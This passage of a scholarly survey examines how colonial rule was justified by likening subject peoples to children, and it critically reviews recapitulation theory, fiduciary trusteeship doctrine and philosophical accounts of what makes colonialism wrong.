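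Kidd rejected the liberal hope because he believed a version of recapitulation. Human beings first developed in the tropics, where life was easiest, and he thought that human character had since evolved in a movement northward. He concluded that the people who still lived in the tropics had stayed near the start, at the same stage in the development of the human race as a child in the development of an individual. In his view they would not develop the region's resources themselves, so Europeans had to govern it "as a trust for civilization". Under this trust, the ruling power could not set tariffs in its own favour or keep the new markets for itself. It had to respect native institutions and religions as far as efficient government allowed, and the public at home had to keep its officials under constant scrutiny.

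Kidd challenged doubters to produce serious facts against him, but his own facts are weak. He relied heavily on the disorder of the Central and South American republics. Yet he described their governments as the rule of a permanent European caste over a large native population, and he quoted a travel writer who found that New York coffee merchants, a German railway company and foreign banks were really in charge. If that is accurate, these republics are not evidence of how native people govern. He also listed Liberia among his proofs, but it had not yet failed, so he relied on a prediction about its future.

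He also inferred that people who had not built European-style states were incapable of building them. A little over a decade later, the anthropologist Boas questioned such inferences in *The mind of primitive man*. He asked whether cultural achievement depends on hereditary aptitude alone, and pointed out that many races had contributed to the origin of civilization. His example was the early civilizations of America, several of which grew up in the tropics.

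Even if Kidd's facts had been better, his conclusion would fit the childhood analogy badly. Parents take charge of a child because the child needs it, but Kidd wanted Europe and America to take charge of the tropics because they needed what grew there. J. A. Hobson's *Imperialism* identifies this need as the first claim in Kidd's case and treats it as an expanded plea of material necessity, like that of a people driven off their land by famine who ask to settle unused land across a border. Such a plea may have some force, but it does not depend on whether the people across the border are mature.

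Kidd also gave up the promise that colonized peoples would come of age. He wrote that there would never be good native government in the tropics "within any time with which we are practically concerned", and he called it a fiction that Britain was in India and Egypt only temporarily. Recapitulation theory makes this conclusion hard to avoid. If races mature over centuries or millennia, no living person under colonial rule will ever count as an adult, however long he lives or however much he learns, whereas under Mill's argument colonized people could at least hope to end their tutelage by learning.

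### Why the biology failed

The Estonian-born embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer had given good reasons to reject recapitulation in 1828, almost forty years before Haeckel stated his law. As Davidson reports, von Baer pointed out that no adult animal has a yolk sac or lives surrounded by embryonic fluid, so an embryo with these features cannot be a copy of any adult. He proposed that embryos first develop the general features of a large group and then the special features of their own kind. A bird embryo and a mammal embryo look alike at first and then diverge, and neither passes through the adult form of any other animal.

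Gill slits show the difference between the two theories. Haeckel took the slits in a human embryo to represent an adult fish. On von Baer's account, fish and human embryos both have slits, which develop into gills in fish and into parts of the jaw and ear in humans. The human embryo never has the structures of an adult fish.

Applied to peoples, von Baer's account would suggest that European children resemble African children, but it gives no reason to expect them to resemble African adults, which is what step (3) of the racial argument asserts. Von Baer also saw how easily the choice of a standard can determine who ranks highest. He imagined embryology textbooks written by birds, who conclude that "We, as fledglings in the nest, are more advanced than they will ever be" because human beings never grow a true feather.

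Haeckel's law nevertheless became far more popular than von Baer's. Barnes explains in *Ontogeny and Phylogeny (1977), by Stephen Jay Gould* that common descent gave biologists a new reason to see an animal's ancestry in its embryo. Darwin relied on von Baer, but many others preferred to interpret embryonic stages as a series of adult ancestors. By the mid-1890s, the British embryologist Adam Sedgwick was collecting exceptions to the law and showing that older results could be explained without it.

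Genetics did more lasting damage to the theory of recapitulation. The theory holds that an ancestor's adult traits appear in the young of its descendants. This requires development to speed up in every line, because otherwise descendants would have no time to add new adult traits at the end. After biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's work in 1900, they came to think of genes as controlling the rates of processes in the body. A change in a gene can slow a process as easily as speed it up, and Gould argues that this destroyed the supposed law of acceleration and recapitulation with it. In the 1920s the British zoologist Walter Garstang drew attention to cases that contradict the law. Some Mexican salamanders, for instance, keep as adults features their ancestors had only when young.

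The people who had borrowed the theory were slow to learn of its problems. Davidson, a professor of education, wrote in 1914 that students of childhood had taken the idea whole from embryology and made it a common claim about the mind, and that "disquieting rumors" from biology had since seriously damaged its prestige. According to Gould, the theory had collapsed completely by the end of the 1920s. Biologists still find individual cases in which a descendant's young resemble an ancestor's adults, but there is no general law from which to infer that any particular group of adults resembles another group's children.

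### Bolk's reversal

The collapse of recapitulation tested whether the ranking of races had ever depended on the evidence. Led by the Dutch anatomist Louis Bolk, anthropologists began to argue that humans had evolved in the opposite way, by keeping into adulthood the features that their ancestors had only when young, a process called neoteny. Adult humans have a bulging skull, a relatively large brain, small jaws and little body hair, all common in young primates.

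If neoteny produced human beings, childlike features are the advanced ones. For half a century, recapitulationists had collected data to show that adults of "lower" races were like white children. Anyone who kept the data but adopted neoteny should have concluded that those races were superior. Gould uses two quotations to show that the ranking stayed the same. In 1890 the American anthropologist Daniel Brinton ranked Africans last on the grounds that they kept more infantile traits as adults. Bolk still ranked them below whites in 1926, but his reason was that they developed past a stage at which whites stop.

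To reach this conclusion, Bolk dropped the old data and found new traits that supported the opposite claim. He observed that black adults had long skulls, dark skin and jutting jaws, while white adults and black babies had shorter skulls, lighter skin and smaller jaws. By this comparison, whites were the more childlike race, and Bolk called them "the most progressive, as being the most retarded", meaning the slowest to develop.

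Bolk was selective in applying the new standard of neoteny, which treated childlike traits as superior. Gould notes that East Asians are more childlike in body than Europeans, and women more so than men. In the 1880s, Cope had treated women's childlike anatomy as a sure sign of inferiority. Under the new theory the same anatomy should have made women superior, but Bolk ignored this implication. Havelock Ellis, an early supporter of neoteny, was more consistent and accepted what it implied about both East Asians and women. Yet he too had written in 1894 that African children are scarcely less intelligent than European ones but grow "stupid and obtuse" as they age.

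Gould concludes that belief in black inferiority came first and determined which facts scientists selected. He chose his quotations to make a point about racist pseudoscience. Brinton and Bolk wrote thirty-six years apart, and neither is shown reversing his own argument to save a conclusion. Ellis's concessions also show that the theory could sway some of its supporters. Still, the comparison is unusually informative because the theory was reversed and both sides had half a century of data available. A ranking that depended on either the theory or the data should have changed, but it did not.

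Defenders of colonial guardianship had another reason to dislike Bolk's theory. Children need guardians because they have not finished developing. Bolk held that adult Africans had developed further than Europeans, so if immaturity justified guardianship, Europeans would have needed guardians rather than Africans.

### Tests of how unschooled adults reason

The failure of recapitulation does not rule out the possibility that some adults reason like children. Psychologists can test that claim without a theory of evolution by giving adults problems and listening to how they answer. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria did this in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia in 1931 and 1932, while collective farming and literacy campaigns were changing village life. He compared peasants who could not read with people from the same region who had a little schooling, many of them active on the new collective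 farms. His team talked with people at length, often in tea houses, and introduced the problems during conversation as if they were riddles.

Several of the problems were syllogisms, in which two statements together imply a conclusion. In the best known, Luria said that all bears in the Far North, where there is snow, are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North, then asked what colour the bears there are. Many of the peasants would not say, replying that they had never been there, that the only bears they had seen were another colour, or that he should ask somebody who had travelled. They did better with problems about things they knew, such as whether cotton can grow in a cold, damp country. Those with some schooling generally drew the conclusion in both kinds of problem.

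Luria thought he was watching people move from practical to abstract thought as their society changed. Soviet critics accused him of insulting the national minorities, and he published the full results only in the 1970s. He explained their thinking by history, not race, but a reader could easily take the answers about bears as evidence that these adults thought like small children.

The peasants' answers do not support that. A man who says he cannot speak about the bears because he has not seen them is drawing a conclusion from the premise that one should vouch only for what one has seen. Courts apply much the same rule to witnesses. He declines to accept a stranger's statement for the sake of argument, which schoolchildren practise when they solve problems about imaginary apples. If he could not reason, familiar subjects should not have helped so much, and a little schooling would be unlikely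 to make the difference.

Luria could not tell which part of the schooled group's experience mattered, because its members had learned to read, sat in classrooms and helped run collective farms. The American psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found a way to separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling among the Vai of Liberia. Some Vai learn the community's own script from friends and relatives and use it for letters and records. Others learn to read Arabic to study the Koran, and some attend government schools that teach in English. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare people who could read but had not attended a Western-style school with people who had attended one and with people who could not read.

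*The Psychology of Literacy* (1981) reported that reading the Vai script brought no general improvement in abstract reasoning. Schooling in English helped with syllogisms, most clearly when people had to explain their answers. The other kinds of literacy helped with tasks that resembled what people used them for. Vai readers, who were used to writing letters, were better at explaining a board game to someone who could not see it. Students of the Koran, who learned long passages by adding a little at a time, were better at memorizing lists built up in the same way.

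Scribner also examined the reasons people gave for their answers to syllogisms. Those who reasoned from the statements in the problem usually reached the right conclusion, whether or not they had been to school. Most mistakes came from people who answered from their own knowledge of the world. Schooling seems mainly to have taught people to treat the problem as self-contained, a useful but narrow skill. Scribner and Cole could not randomly assign people to schools, so some of the difference between schooled and unschooled people may reflect who attended or what else they did. None of these problems measured how well the villagers farmed, traded or settled disputes, which is much closer to what managing one's own affairs requires.

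## The view that rule over another people is a trust

Some writers who compared subject peoples with wards argued that the comparison restricts a ruler more than it licenses him, because even a people that really did need a guardian would be entitled to an honest one. Vitoria had already required Spanish rule to serve the Indians' welfare, but he left enforcement to the ruler's conscience. Courts do not rely on a guardian's conscience, and the doctrine of trusteeship is meant to hold rulers to the same standards as guardians.

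### What a fiduciary owes

A fiduciary holds power over another party's interests and must use it for that party's benefit. *Fiduciary Political Theory* (Leib and Galoob 2016) lists lawyers, trustees, company officers and guardians as standard examples. Guardianship is among the oldest, and *Empire and the Political Economy of Fiduciary Law* (Davis 2023) traces it to two institutions of Roman law, one for children who had no father in authority over them and the other for adults who could not manage their own affairs.

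Fiduciaries usually owe a duty of care, which means managing the other person's affairs with reasonable competence, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting that person's interests before their own. *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory* (Criddle and Fox-Decent, 2016) describes two strict rules that courts use to enforce loyalty. The no-conflict rule bars a fiduciary from entering a transaction in which he has a personal interest unless the beneficiary consents. The no-profit rule requires him to hand over any profit he was not authorized to make. Good intentions are no defence to a breach of either rule.

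The English case of *Keech v Sandford* (1726) shows how strict these rules are. A trustee held the lease of a market on behalf of a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took a new one for himself. The court made him give it up, along with the profits, even though the child could not have had it. The judge feared that if trustees could keep such leases, they would seldom manage to renew them for the children.

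A fiduciary must also account for what he has received and spent, and a court can replace one who seriously breaches his duties. These safeguards depend on a third party, since a small child cannot read accounts or bring a lawsuit.

### Burke on the East India Company

In December 1783 the politician Edmund Burke applied these ideas to the government of India. He was supporting Charles James Fox's bill to put the East India Company under new management. Opponents said the bill violated the Company's chartered rights. In *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783*, Burke conceded that the Company had honestly paid for these rights, which gave it an army of sixty thousand men and power over the lives of thirty million people. But he said that its charter, unlike Magna Carta, created power rather than limiting it.

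Burke argued that people are naturally equal, so any political power over them is artificial and must ultimately be used for their benefit. He considered such power a trust. He thought that anyone who held a trust had to answer for it, and that the trust ended if the holder departed substantially from its purpose. The East India Company had received its power from Parliament, so it had to answer to Parliament. Burke admitted that Parliament had sold the Company its authority but denied that it had sold its control, because Parliament had no right to sell its duties.

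He thought an abuse justified removing a government only if it affected something important and was great, habitual and incurable under the existing arrangement. He thought the Company's abuses met all these conditions. The bill failed, and Parliament soon passed a different reform.

Burke's argument does not require the ruled to be immature. He described Indians as a people who had been civilized for ages while the British "were yet in the woods", and he compared India's princes with those of Germany. He came closer to describing the Company's officials as immature. In *Speech in Commons on India, 1783*, an excerpt from the same debate, he called them "Young men (boys almost)" who came to make a quick fortune and governed without sympathy for the natives. He thought that all political power was a trust, including Parliament's power over Britain. Because this principle applies to every government,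 it can guide a ruler in using power he already has, but it cannot show that one people needs another to govern it.

Burke also made the Company accountable to a Parliament in which Indians had no representatives. He acknowledged that Parliament held its own authority in trust, but the only check he mentioned was the judgement of the world.

### How a duty to Native nations became a power over them

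Native peoples in North America had long used kinship terms in diplomacy. According to Davis, a people that relied on another for military protection might call it "father", and Native diplomats sometimes had to remind the English that the word did not mean submission. American courts later gave the comparison a different meaning.

After gold was discovered on Cherokee land, Georgia passed laws that claimed to govern it. The Cherokee Nation asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia, but in *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831) the Court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that the Cherokee were a "domestic dependent nation", not a foreign state that could sue there, and that the tribes' relation to the United States "resembles that of a ward to his guardian". The lawyer Peter d'Errico, in a column for ICT, a Native American news outlet, points out that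 Marshall offered this only as an analogy. He argues that the analogy helped the federal government keep the states away from Native lands while denying the tribes full sovereignty.

In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Cherokee's lawyers offered a better reading of the nation's dependence, comparing it with weak European states that had accepted a stronger state's protection by treaty but still governed themselves. The Court agreed and held that Georgia had no authority in Cherokee territory. On this view, the United States owed the Cherokee what it had promised them, but the promise gave it no general right to run their affairs. The federal government nevertheless drove them from their homeland.

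In *United States v. Kagama* (1886) the Court used wardship to support federal power over the tribes themselves. The case concerned an act of Congress that let federal courts try Native Americans for murder and other serious crimes against one another on reservations. The Court could not find this power in the Constitution's clause on trade with the tribes. It called the tribes wards of the nation and reasoned that their weakness created a duty to protect them, and that the power came with the duty. It acknowledged that the federal government's dealings with them had largely caused this weakness.

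A duty to bring up a child does imply some authority over it, but a duty to protect someone justifies only the powers that protection requires. The tribes needed protection mainly from settlers and state governments, yet the act in *Kagama* extended federal control over the tribes' own members. A private guardian who had impoverished his ward would risk removal, whereas the Court treated the harm the federal government had done to the tribes as a reason to give it more authority. *Sovereignty and Dependence in the American Empire* (2024) discusses how wardship infantilized Native nations in a part titled "Wards of the Nation". The article argues that the Constitution and the Supreme Court have long been complicit in empire, and that only democratic politics and social movements can undo the dependence that colonial rule left.

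*Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) concerned the policy of allotment, under which Congress divided tribal land into individual plots and opened much of the rest to white settlers. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued with other Kiowa, Comanche and Apache leaders to stop it. An 1867 treaty required the signatures of three-quarters of the tribes' adult men before the tribes gave up any more land, and the plaintiffs said the government had not properly obtained them. The Court held that Congress could override the treaty and that judges had to presume Congress had acted in good faith. Davis reports that the Court described allotment as a "mere change in the form of investment", which a trustee was entitled to make.

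A judge would not presume that a private trustee had acted in good faith if he sold his ward's land to his own friends and relatives, against the terms of the trust. Congress was in much the same position, because many of the voters to whom it answered wanted the land. Yet the Court let Congress keep a trustee's discretion without applying the rules that make such discretion safe.

Some of the duty remains. D'Errico describes two cases about land belonging to the Quinault people of Washington State. In 1980 the Court held that the law behind allotment had created only a limited trust, but in 1983 it found an enforceable duty in other laws on the government's management of timber, land and funds. D'Errico's conclusion that the trust gives the government title without responsibility is therefore too sweeping. Still, the Court does not hold the government to a private trustee's standard. Davis,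 in *The false promise of fiduciary government* (2014), discusses a case in which the Jicarilla Apache Nation asked to see documents about the alleged mismanagement of its trust funds. A private trustee must usually show the beneficiary any legal advice about running the trust. The Court let the government withhold such advice, partly because the government represents many competing public interests, although in private law competing interests are a reason for stricter rules.

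### The sacred trust of civilization

After the First World War, Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations (1919) placed Germany's colonies and the Arab provinces of the Ottoman Empire under what became known as mandates. The text, given in the United Nations' *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations*, applies to "peoples not yet able to stand by themselves" in the modern world and calls their well-being and development "a sacred trust of civilization". It entrusted their "tutelage" to advanced nations with suitable resources, experience or location, which would exercise it on the League's behalf.

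The article varied the terms according to a people's supposed stage of development. It provisionally recognized some former Ottoman communities as independent nations that needed advice until they could stand alone, and made their wishes a principal consideration in choosing who would advise them. In Central Africa the guardian governed directly, but had to suppress the slave trade, respect freedom of conscience and give other League members equal opportunities to trade. In South West Africa and the Pacific islands, the guardian could govern under its own laws and treat the land as part of its territory. The peoples classed as least mature thus received the weakest protection, although they would have the most trouble resisting a bad guardian.

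Davis notes that the South African general Jan Smuts originally proposed mandates for parts of Europe that had belonged to the fallen empires. The American president, Woodrow Wilson, made a counterproposal that limited mandates to peoples outside Europe, and his version prevailed. Poles and Czechs had also gone a long time without governing themselves, so a lack of recent experience in self-government does not explain why the mandates excluded Europeans.

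Article 22, however, required outsiders to examine the guardian's conduct, a condition that the childhood analogy usually lacks. Each mandatory power, as the League called these guardians, had to report every year to the League's Council, and a permanent commission examined the reports. The article also described the trust as one for the peoples' own well-being. Other versions were less clear about whom the trust was for. Kidd had written of a trust for civilization, and Frederick Lugard, a former governor-general of Nigeria, held in *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa* (1922) that Europeans had a duty both to civilize Africans and to develop Africa's resources for the world, and Africans could not refuse. Where the interests of Africans and the rest of the world conflicted, a trustee for both could defend almost any way of dividing the benefits.

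### The state as everyone's fiduciary

The Canadian legal scholar Evan Fox-Decent and his American co-author Evan Criddle have revived the idea of trusteeship without the claim that some peoples are immature. They argue in *The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights* (2010) that every state is a fiduciary for everyone under its power, citizen or not, and that human rights are what it owes them in that role. In their view, the state must not hold arbitrary power over people, which they call domination, or treat them as mere means to its ends.

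Fox-Decent and Criddle draw on Kant's account of parents and children in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). Kant argued that parents bring a person into the world without his consent and on their own initiative, and so must make him as content with his condition as they can. Because the child is a free being, they may not treat him as property they have made. Fox-Decent and Criddle argue that the state is in a similar position, since it assumes powers that its subjects cannot resist and did not individually agree to, and that it can rightfully hold these powers only on its subjects' behalf.

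This theory bases the parent's duty on the parent's unilateral act, so it applies equally to subjects who are fully competent. Defenders of empire instead inferred the adult's right to rule from the child's incapacity. The theory is also compatible with Kant's attack on fatherly government, because the state's duty under it is to provide equal security under law, not to make people happy in the way the state thinks best.

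The comparison is less helpful when one people conquers another. Parents cannot undo a birth, so they can only care for the child, but a conqueror can usually leave. Criddle and Fox-Decent note that international law treats a military occupier as a trustee for the people it occupies. That rule is sensible, but it does not make the occupation legitimate. Criddle and Fox-Decent also recognize a people's right to self-determination, and a defender of their theory could say that a conqueror breaches its trust by staying.

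### Objections to the fiduciary theory

Leib and Galoob think that fiduciary ideas suit some areas of public law, such as judging, but not international law. They say a fiduciary has to deliberate properly, act for the right reasons and keep looking for new information about the beneficiary's interests, while international law is mostly concerned with what states do. They imagine a state that refuses to extradite people to a neighbour that tortures prisoners. The state doesn't know about the torture and refuses only to please a third country. It has complied with human rights law, they argue, but a fiduciary who acted for that reason would have been disloyal.

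Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that this confuses a loyal friend with a legal fiduciary. Courts cannot compel people to have good motives, and a trustee who carries out his duties only because he fears a lawsuit has broken no rule. They also deny that only outcomes matter in international law. In *Agiza v. Sweden*, a United Nations committee held that a state can violate the ban on deporting people to face torture even if no torture follows, because the wrong is disregarding a serious risk. Their reply seems right about the law, and it helps critics of empire. Mill had struggled to explain why a despot would sincerely want to improve his subjects. Under the no-profit rule, even a ruler who sincerely wanted this would be in breach if he enriched himself at their expense.

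A more difficult problem, which Davis (2018) raises in *The Private Law State*, is that a state serves millions of people who want different things, while a private trustee usually has a few identifiable beneficiaries. Trust law can require a trustee to treat several beneficiaries even-handedly, but this gives a minority little protection when the majority elects the trustee. Davis argues that the rules of private law fit a state worse the more precisely lawyers copy them, but that relying more on general principles leaves more questions unresolved. He still defends the approach, with qualifications, because it offers a language for making moral claims against states that would otherwise stand outside the law.

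Davis also objects that trusteeship helped make colonialism respectable. Leib and Galoob acknowledge this history but say that the modern theory differs significantly from earlier uses. They are right, since the modern theory gives no people a special claim to rule another. But many colonial governments also said they ruled for their subjects' benefit, so adopting the principle gives little protection unless somebody can enforce it.

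The legal theorist Nicole Roughan, in *Public/Private Distortions and State-Indigenous Fiduciary Relationships* (2018), argues that applying the theory to Indigenous claims mixes legal claims with political ones and confuses the public and private roles of both parties. She welcomes the *Wakatū* decision of 2017, in which New Zealand's Supreme Court upheld the private rights of Māori claimants against the Crown. The claim concerned land that the Crown had promised in the 1840s to reserve for its Māori owners, so the promise, the property and the group of people were all definite. If the state is everyone's fiduciary, such a group may seem to be owed only what every subject is owed. Fox-Decent and Criddle could answer that a general duty allows for additional, specific ones, as a doctor with a duty to all her patients can also make a promise to one of them. That would preserve the claim in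 *Wakatū*, but the claim would rest on the promise and not on the state's general role.

### Who appoints, audits and removes a state

A court that appoints a private guardian is supposed to have no stake in the ward's property. If it has one, the other rules of guardianship may not protect the ward. In 1923 the Dakota writer Zitkala-Ŝa investigated guardianship in eastern Oklahoma, where, as Davis recounts, elected county judges declared Native people incompetent and gave the management of their estates to political friends. She and her co-authors called the result "legalized robbery". Colonial powers generally appointed themselves as guardians. Under the League of Nations, the victorious powers divided the mandates among themselves, and Davis suggests that trusteeship often did more to settle relations between rival guardians than between guardian and ward.

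Auditing is easier to arrange, but an auditor who depends on the guardian for information may learn very little. In 1838 the British government set up a protectorate for Aboriginal people at Port Phillip in Australia and told its officials to report on their work twice a year. One of them, Edward Stone Parker, reported average daily attendance at his station over eight years. The figures were almost certainly a fantasy, reflecting his hope that the local Taungurung people would settle down and farm. The League of Nations' commission asked better questions. The 118 it drew up in 1926 for the African and Pacific mandates included how much the government collected from the inhabitants in taxes and how much it spent on their welfare. The commission also accepted petitions from inhabitants, within limits. It could embarrass a government that answered badly, but only had the power to advise the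 League's Council.

Of the features of a legal trust, the power to remove a bad trustee has the weakest counterpart in colonial rule. Parliament could take India away from the East India Company because the Company was its subordinate, but no court had such authority over Parliament. Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant contained no procedure for taking a mandate away from a power that abused it. Locke, who also described government as a trust, thought that under ordinary governments the people should judge whether their rulers had broken the trust, just as anyone who appoints a deputy may dismiss him. A colonial trustee could not accept this answer without giving up his claim to rule, because he held that the people were not yet competent to judge.

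## The view that treating competent adults as minors is wrong even when it benefits them

Trust law protects wards from bad guardians but does little for an adult who never needed one. Suppose a colonial trustee kept honest accounts, took no profit and left the people richer and healthier, whether or not any real colonial ruler did so. If the people were competent adults, he still made decisions that were theirs to make, and Kant would have called him a despot however kind he was. Several philosophers now agree that such a ruler would do wrong but disagree about why. One answer concerns his belief that the people are incompetent, and others concern the political relation he sets up with them.

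### The nonautonomy assumption

Agrawal and Buchanan (2025) argue in *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism* that colonizers regarded the colonized as incapable of managing their own affairs, and so gave them the status of minors or mentally incompetent adults. They call this the nonautonomy assumption. They think it grounded the other most serious wrongs of colonialism, severe economic injustice and practices of humiliation, or made them easier to commit. Because a guardian controls his ward's property, the Supreme Court could treat the break-up of tribal land as a change of investment. An official who thinks of a grown man as a boy will also find it natural to scold and punish him like one.

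Agrawal and Buchanan call the nonautonomy assumption the fundamental wrong of colonialism, meaning that the other serious wrongs derive from it "and/or" that it violates a more basic moral principle than they do. Weltman (2026), in *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*, complains that this definition is hard to parse, and he has a point, because an assumption can meet one half without meeting the other. A settler's mistaken belief that some land is empty, for example, could lead to many wrongs without violating any deep principle. Agrawal and Buchanan seem to think that the nonautonomy assumption meets both halves. They argue that denying people's autonomy is more basic than denying them political self-management. This is plausible, since a person who cannot run his own life can hardly help to run a country, while a person without a vote may still run his own farm and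 family.

Agrawal and Buchanan also claim that their account, unlike purely political ones, makes sense of the ideas of neocolonialism, in which powerful countries dominate formally independent states, and internal colonialism, in which a state treats a group within its own borders like a colony. They believe independence gave former colonies their own governments but did not end the inequalities of power, or the failure to regard weaker peoples as equals, that went with colonial rule.

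### Accounts that put the wrong in the political relation

Agrawal and Buchanan criticize three philosophers who looked for a per se wrong of colonialism, one that would be present even in a colony without killing, enslavement or theft. The earliest of the three accounts, Lea Ypi's *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), argues that colonialism creates and upholds a political association that denies its members equal and reciprocal terms. The colonizer may do this by imposing the association, by giving it unequal institutions, or both. Ypi's argument does not depend on any people's right to its territory. She follows Kant in thinking that peoples who come into contact have a duty to set up fair institutions together, but nobody may enforce this duty by conquest. If Susan and Lina ought to agree on terms and Lina wrongly refuses to talk, Susan still may not assault her to make her talk.

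Ypi holds that even a signed agreement may fall short of equal terms. In the English text of the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, by which Britain annexed New Zealand, Māori chiefs ceded all their rights and powers of sovereignty. In the Māori text, they gave up "the government over their land" but kept the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship, which is close to what sovereignty means.

Very few citizens of any country have consented to its government, so Ypi has to explain why ordinary states do not commit the same wrong as colonialism. She replies that colonialism resembles a forced marriage, while citizens of a state are more like children in a family, who did not choose it but will one day run the household. Ypi therefore compares the colonized to an adult married against her will, rather than to children, as defenders of empire had done.

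Laura Valentini, in *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism* (2015), tests Ypi's account with an imaginary case. Sweden peacefully takes over Canada without asking, governs it reasonably justly, and gives every Canadian an equal right to take part in political decisions. Ypi's account implies that the takeover is wrong, and Valentini asks whom it wrongs.

One answer is that Swedish rule wrongs individual Canadians by controlling them without their consent or against their will. But the police do nothing wrong when they stop a violent attacker who has not consented to the law, and democratic governments routinely act against the will of outvoted minorities. On this view, a few anarchists would be enough to make Sweden's government of Sweden wrongful in the same way as colonial rule. Ypi's comparison with a family does not seem to help, because the Canadians in this example can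 vote from the start, while the children are still waiting for a say in how the family is run.

The other answer is that Sweden wrongs Canada as a collective agent with a will of its own. Valentini objects that this makes groups basic units of moral concern, when they matter only because of what they do for individuals. A tyrannical state might oppose a takeover that its subjects would welcome, and it is hard to believe that the state's refusal should count. The principle could be limited to groups that treat their members reasonably justly. But Valentini thinks that many colonized communities, like their colonizers, probably did not meet that standard, so the narrower principle would not cover much of actual colonialism. She concludes that colonialism was abhorrent for countless reasons but involved no further procedural wrong distinctive to it.

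Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, offers a better way to connect the group with its members. She distinguishes people's interests as "takers", who benefit from good institutions, from their interests as "makers", who create those institutions together. She imagines that in 2011 France had overthrown Muammar Qaddafi, annexed Libya, governed it justly and given Libyans the same vote as everyone else in the republic. Stilz thinks Libyans could still object, even though they would have had good government and democracy. She also cites the real cases of Ireland, which elected members to the British Parliament from 1801, and Algeria, where France gave the vote to all adult Algerians in the 1950s. Many people in both countries remained alienated and wanted independence.

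Stilz concludes that a state may rule a population only if it protects their basic rights and a wide majority of them freely affirm their political cooperation. The objections of a handful of anarchists therefore do not make a state illegitimate. Stilz accepts that a conqueror's rule can become legitimate under these conditions, and gives the example of Hawaii, which the United States annexed after American planters had overthrown its monarchy, and whose voters later overwhelmingly chose statehood. On her account, rule can also be wrong without treating adults as minors. By the late 1950s Algerians were legally full citizens, but they objected to French rule because they did not want to belong to France.

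In *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, Renzo (2019) compares a benign colonial power with a benevolent slave owner, who does wrong however kind he is. He thinks Valentini's objection to Ypi's account would fail if Ypi spoke of rule against people's will instead of rule without their consent, since most French citizens support French institutions and most Algerians rejected them. He still rejects Ypi's account because it would also cover Russia's 2014 annexation of Crimea, which he does not regard as colonialism. In his view, colonialism distinctively undermines a political community's capacity to shape its future through its own choices.

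Renzo uses an example from family life to explain why this matters to individuals. He and his wife have an interest in deciding together how to raise their children. If they disagreed and an outsider forced them to do what Renzo preferred, the outsider would still wrong him, because the decision would no longer be the family's. Each spouse has this interest, so Renzo does not have to treat the couple as having moral standing of its own. But he adds that others must respect a group's decisions only if the group is reasonably just, so Valentini's doubt about precolonial societies applies to his argument too.

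Agrawal and Buchanan object that all three accounts neglect economic injustice and humiliation. Weltman replies that they misread their opponents, who were not trying to say which wrong was the worst or led to the others. Ypi writes that an account of colonial brutality would capture most of the wrong, and that she wants to explain what would still be wrong without the brutality. Weltman is right about this. But he also supposes that benign colonialism would lack the wrong that Agrawal and Buchanan consider fundamental, and whether it would depends on the kind of benevolence. In Stilz's example, France treats Libyans as voters and so as competent adults. Mill's ideal administrator in India, who governs people kindly until he judges them ready, relies on the nonautonomy assumption more openly than a plunderer would.

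### Virginia, Algeria and Korea

Weltman's other objection is historical. If the nonautonomy assumption is the fundamental wrong of colonialism, it should be present in typical and terrible cases, but he describes three where he thinks it was missing, at least when colonization began.

The first example is Virginia, where King James I's charter required the colonists to send him a fifth of the gold and silver they mined. The charter called the inhabitants "Infidels and Savages", but it also let the colonists issue coins to make trade with them easier. Weltman infers that the English expected to deal with rational people. But this doesn't show that the English thought the inhabitants could govern themselves, since a shopkeeper will sell sweets to a child without thinking the child can do so. The charter also hoped that the colonists would in time bring the inhabitants "to human Civility, and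 to a settled and quiet Government", which sounds like tutelage. Still, the king's share of the gold did not depend on that hope, so the colony did have purposes that required no view about anyone's competence.

France's pretext for invading Algeria in 1830 was that the dey, who ruled Algiers for the Ottoman Empire, had struck the French consul in the face during a dispute over French debts. Weltman argues that the blow would have been less insulting if the French had believed the Algerians were childlike. But only the dey struck the consul, and a government can hold a ruler responsible while thinking his subjects immature. King Charles X also wanted to present his monarchy as the Christian defender of civilization against Muslim tyranny. This motive shows contempt for the dey's government, but it does not imply that Algerians could not govern themselves. The example therefore works fairly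 well for the invasion, but not for the later period, when, as Ypi notes, France described its policy in Algeria as a civilizing mission.

Weltman says that in Korea, Japan wanted to protect its sovereignty by controlling the surrounding area and to play a larger international role. He adds that the colonial government clashed with Japanese settlers because it treated Koreans as potential citizens, while the settlers saw them as barbarians. Japan's strategic motive is good evidence for his view, since a state can want a buffer against its rivals whatever it thinks of the people living there. The clash with the settlers is weaker evidence, because a government that decides when potential citizens become citizens is in much the same position as a guardian. The settlers seem to have already held something close to the nonautonomy assumption.

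These cases mostly concern why colonizers came, and Agrawal and Buchanan could answer that greed may motivate a conquest while a belief about the conquered makes it seem permissible. Weltman himself thinks the most charitable reading of "fundamental" is that the assumption was supposed to justify the other wrongs. But colonizers had other justifications. Vitoria, for instance, claimed that Spain had a right to travel and trade, and this claim did not depend on denying that the Indians could reason. So the childhood analogy probably explains a good deal about how liberal states justified governing colonies over long periods, but much less about why they conquered them or took their wealth.

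Agrawal and Buchanan could also say that what matters is how colonizers treated people, whatever they believed. Someone who disposes of another adult's land without asking treats him as if he had no authority over it, even if he privately thinks him shrewd. Their account would then cover all three cases. But the fundamental wrong would be overriding people's authority over their own affairs, which is much closer to the political accounts they criticize.

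### Why a benefit may not excuse the interference

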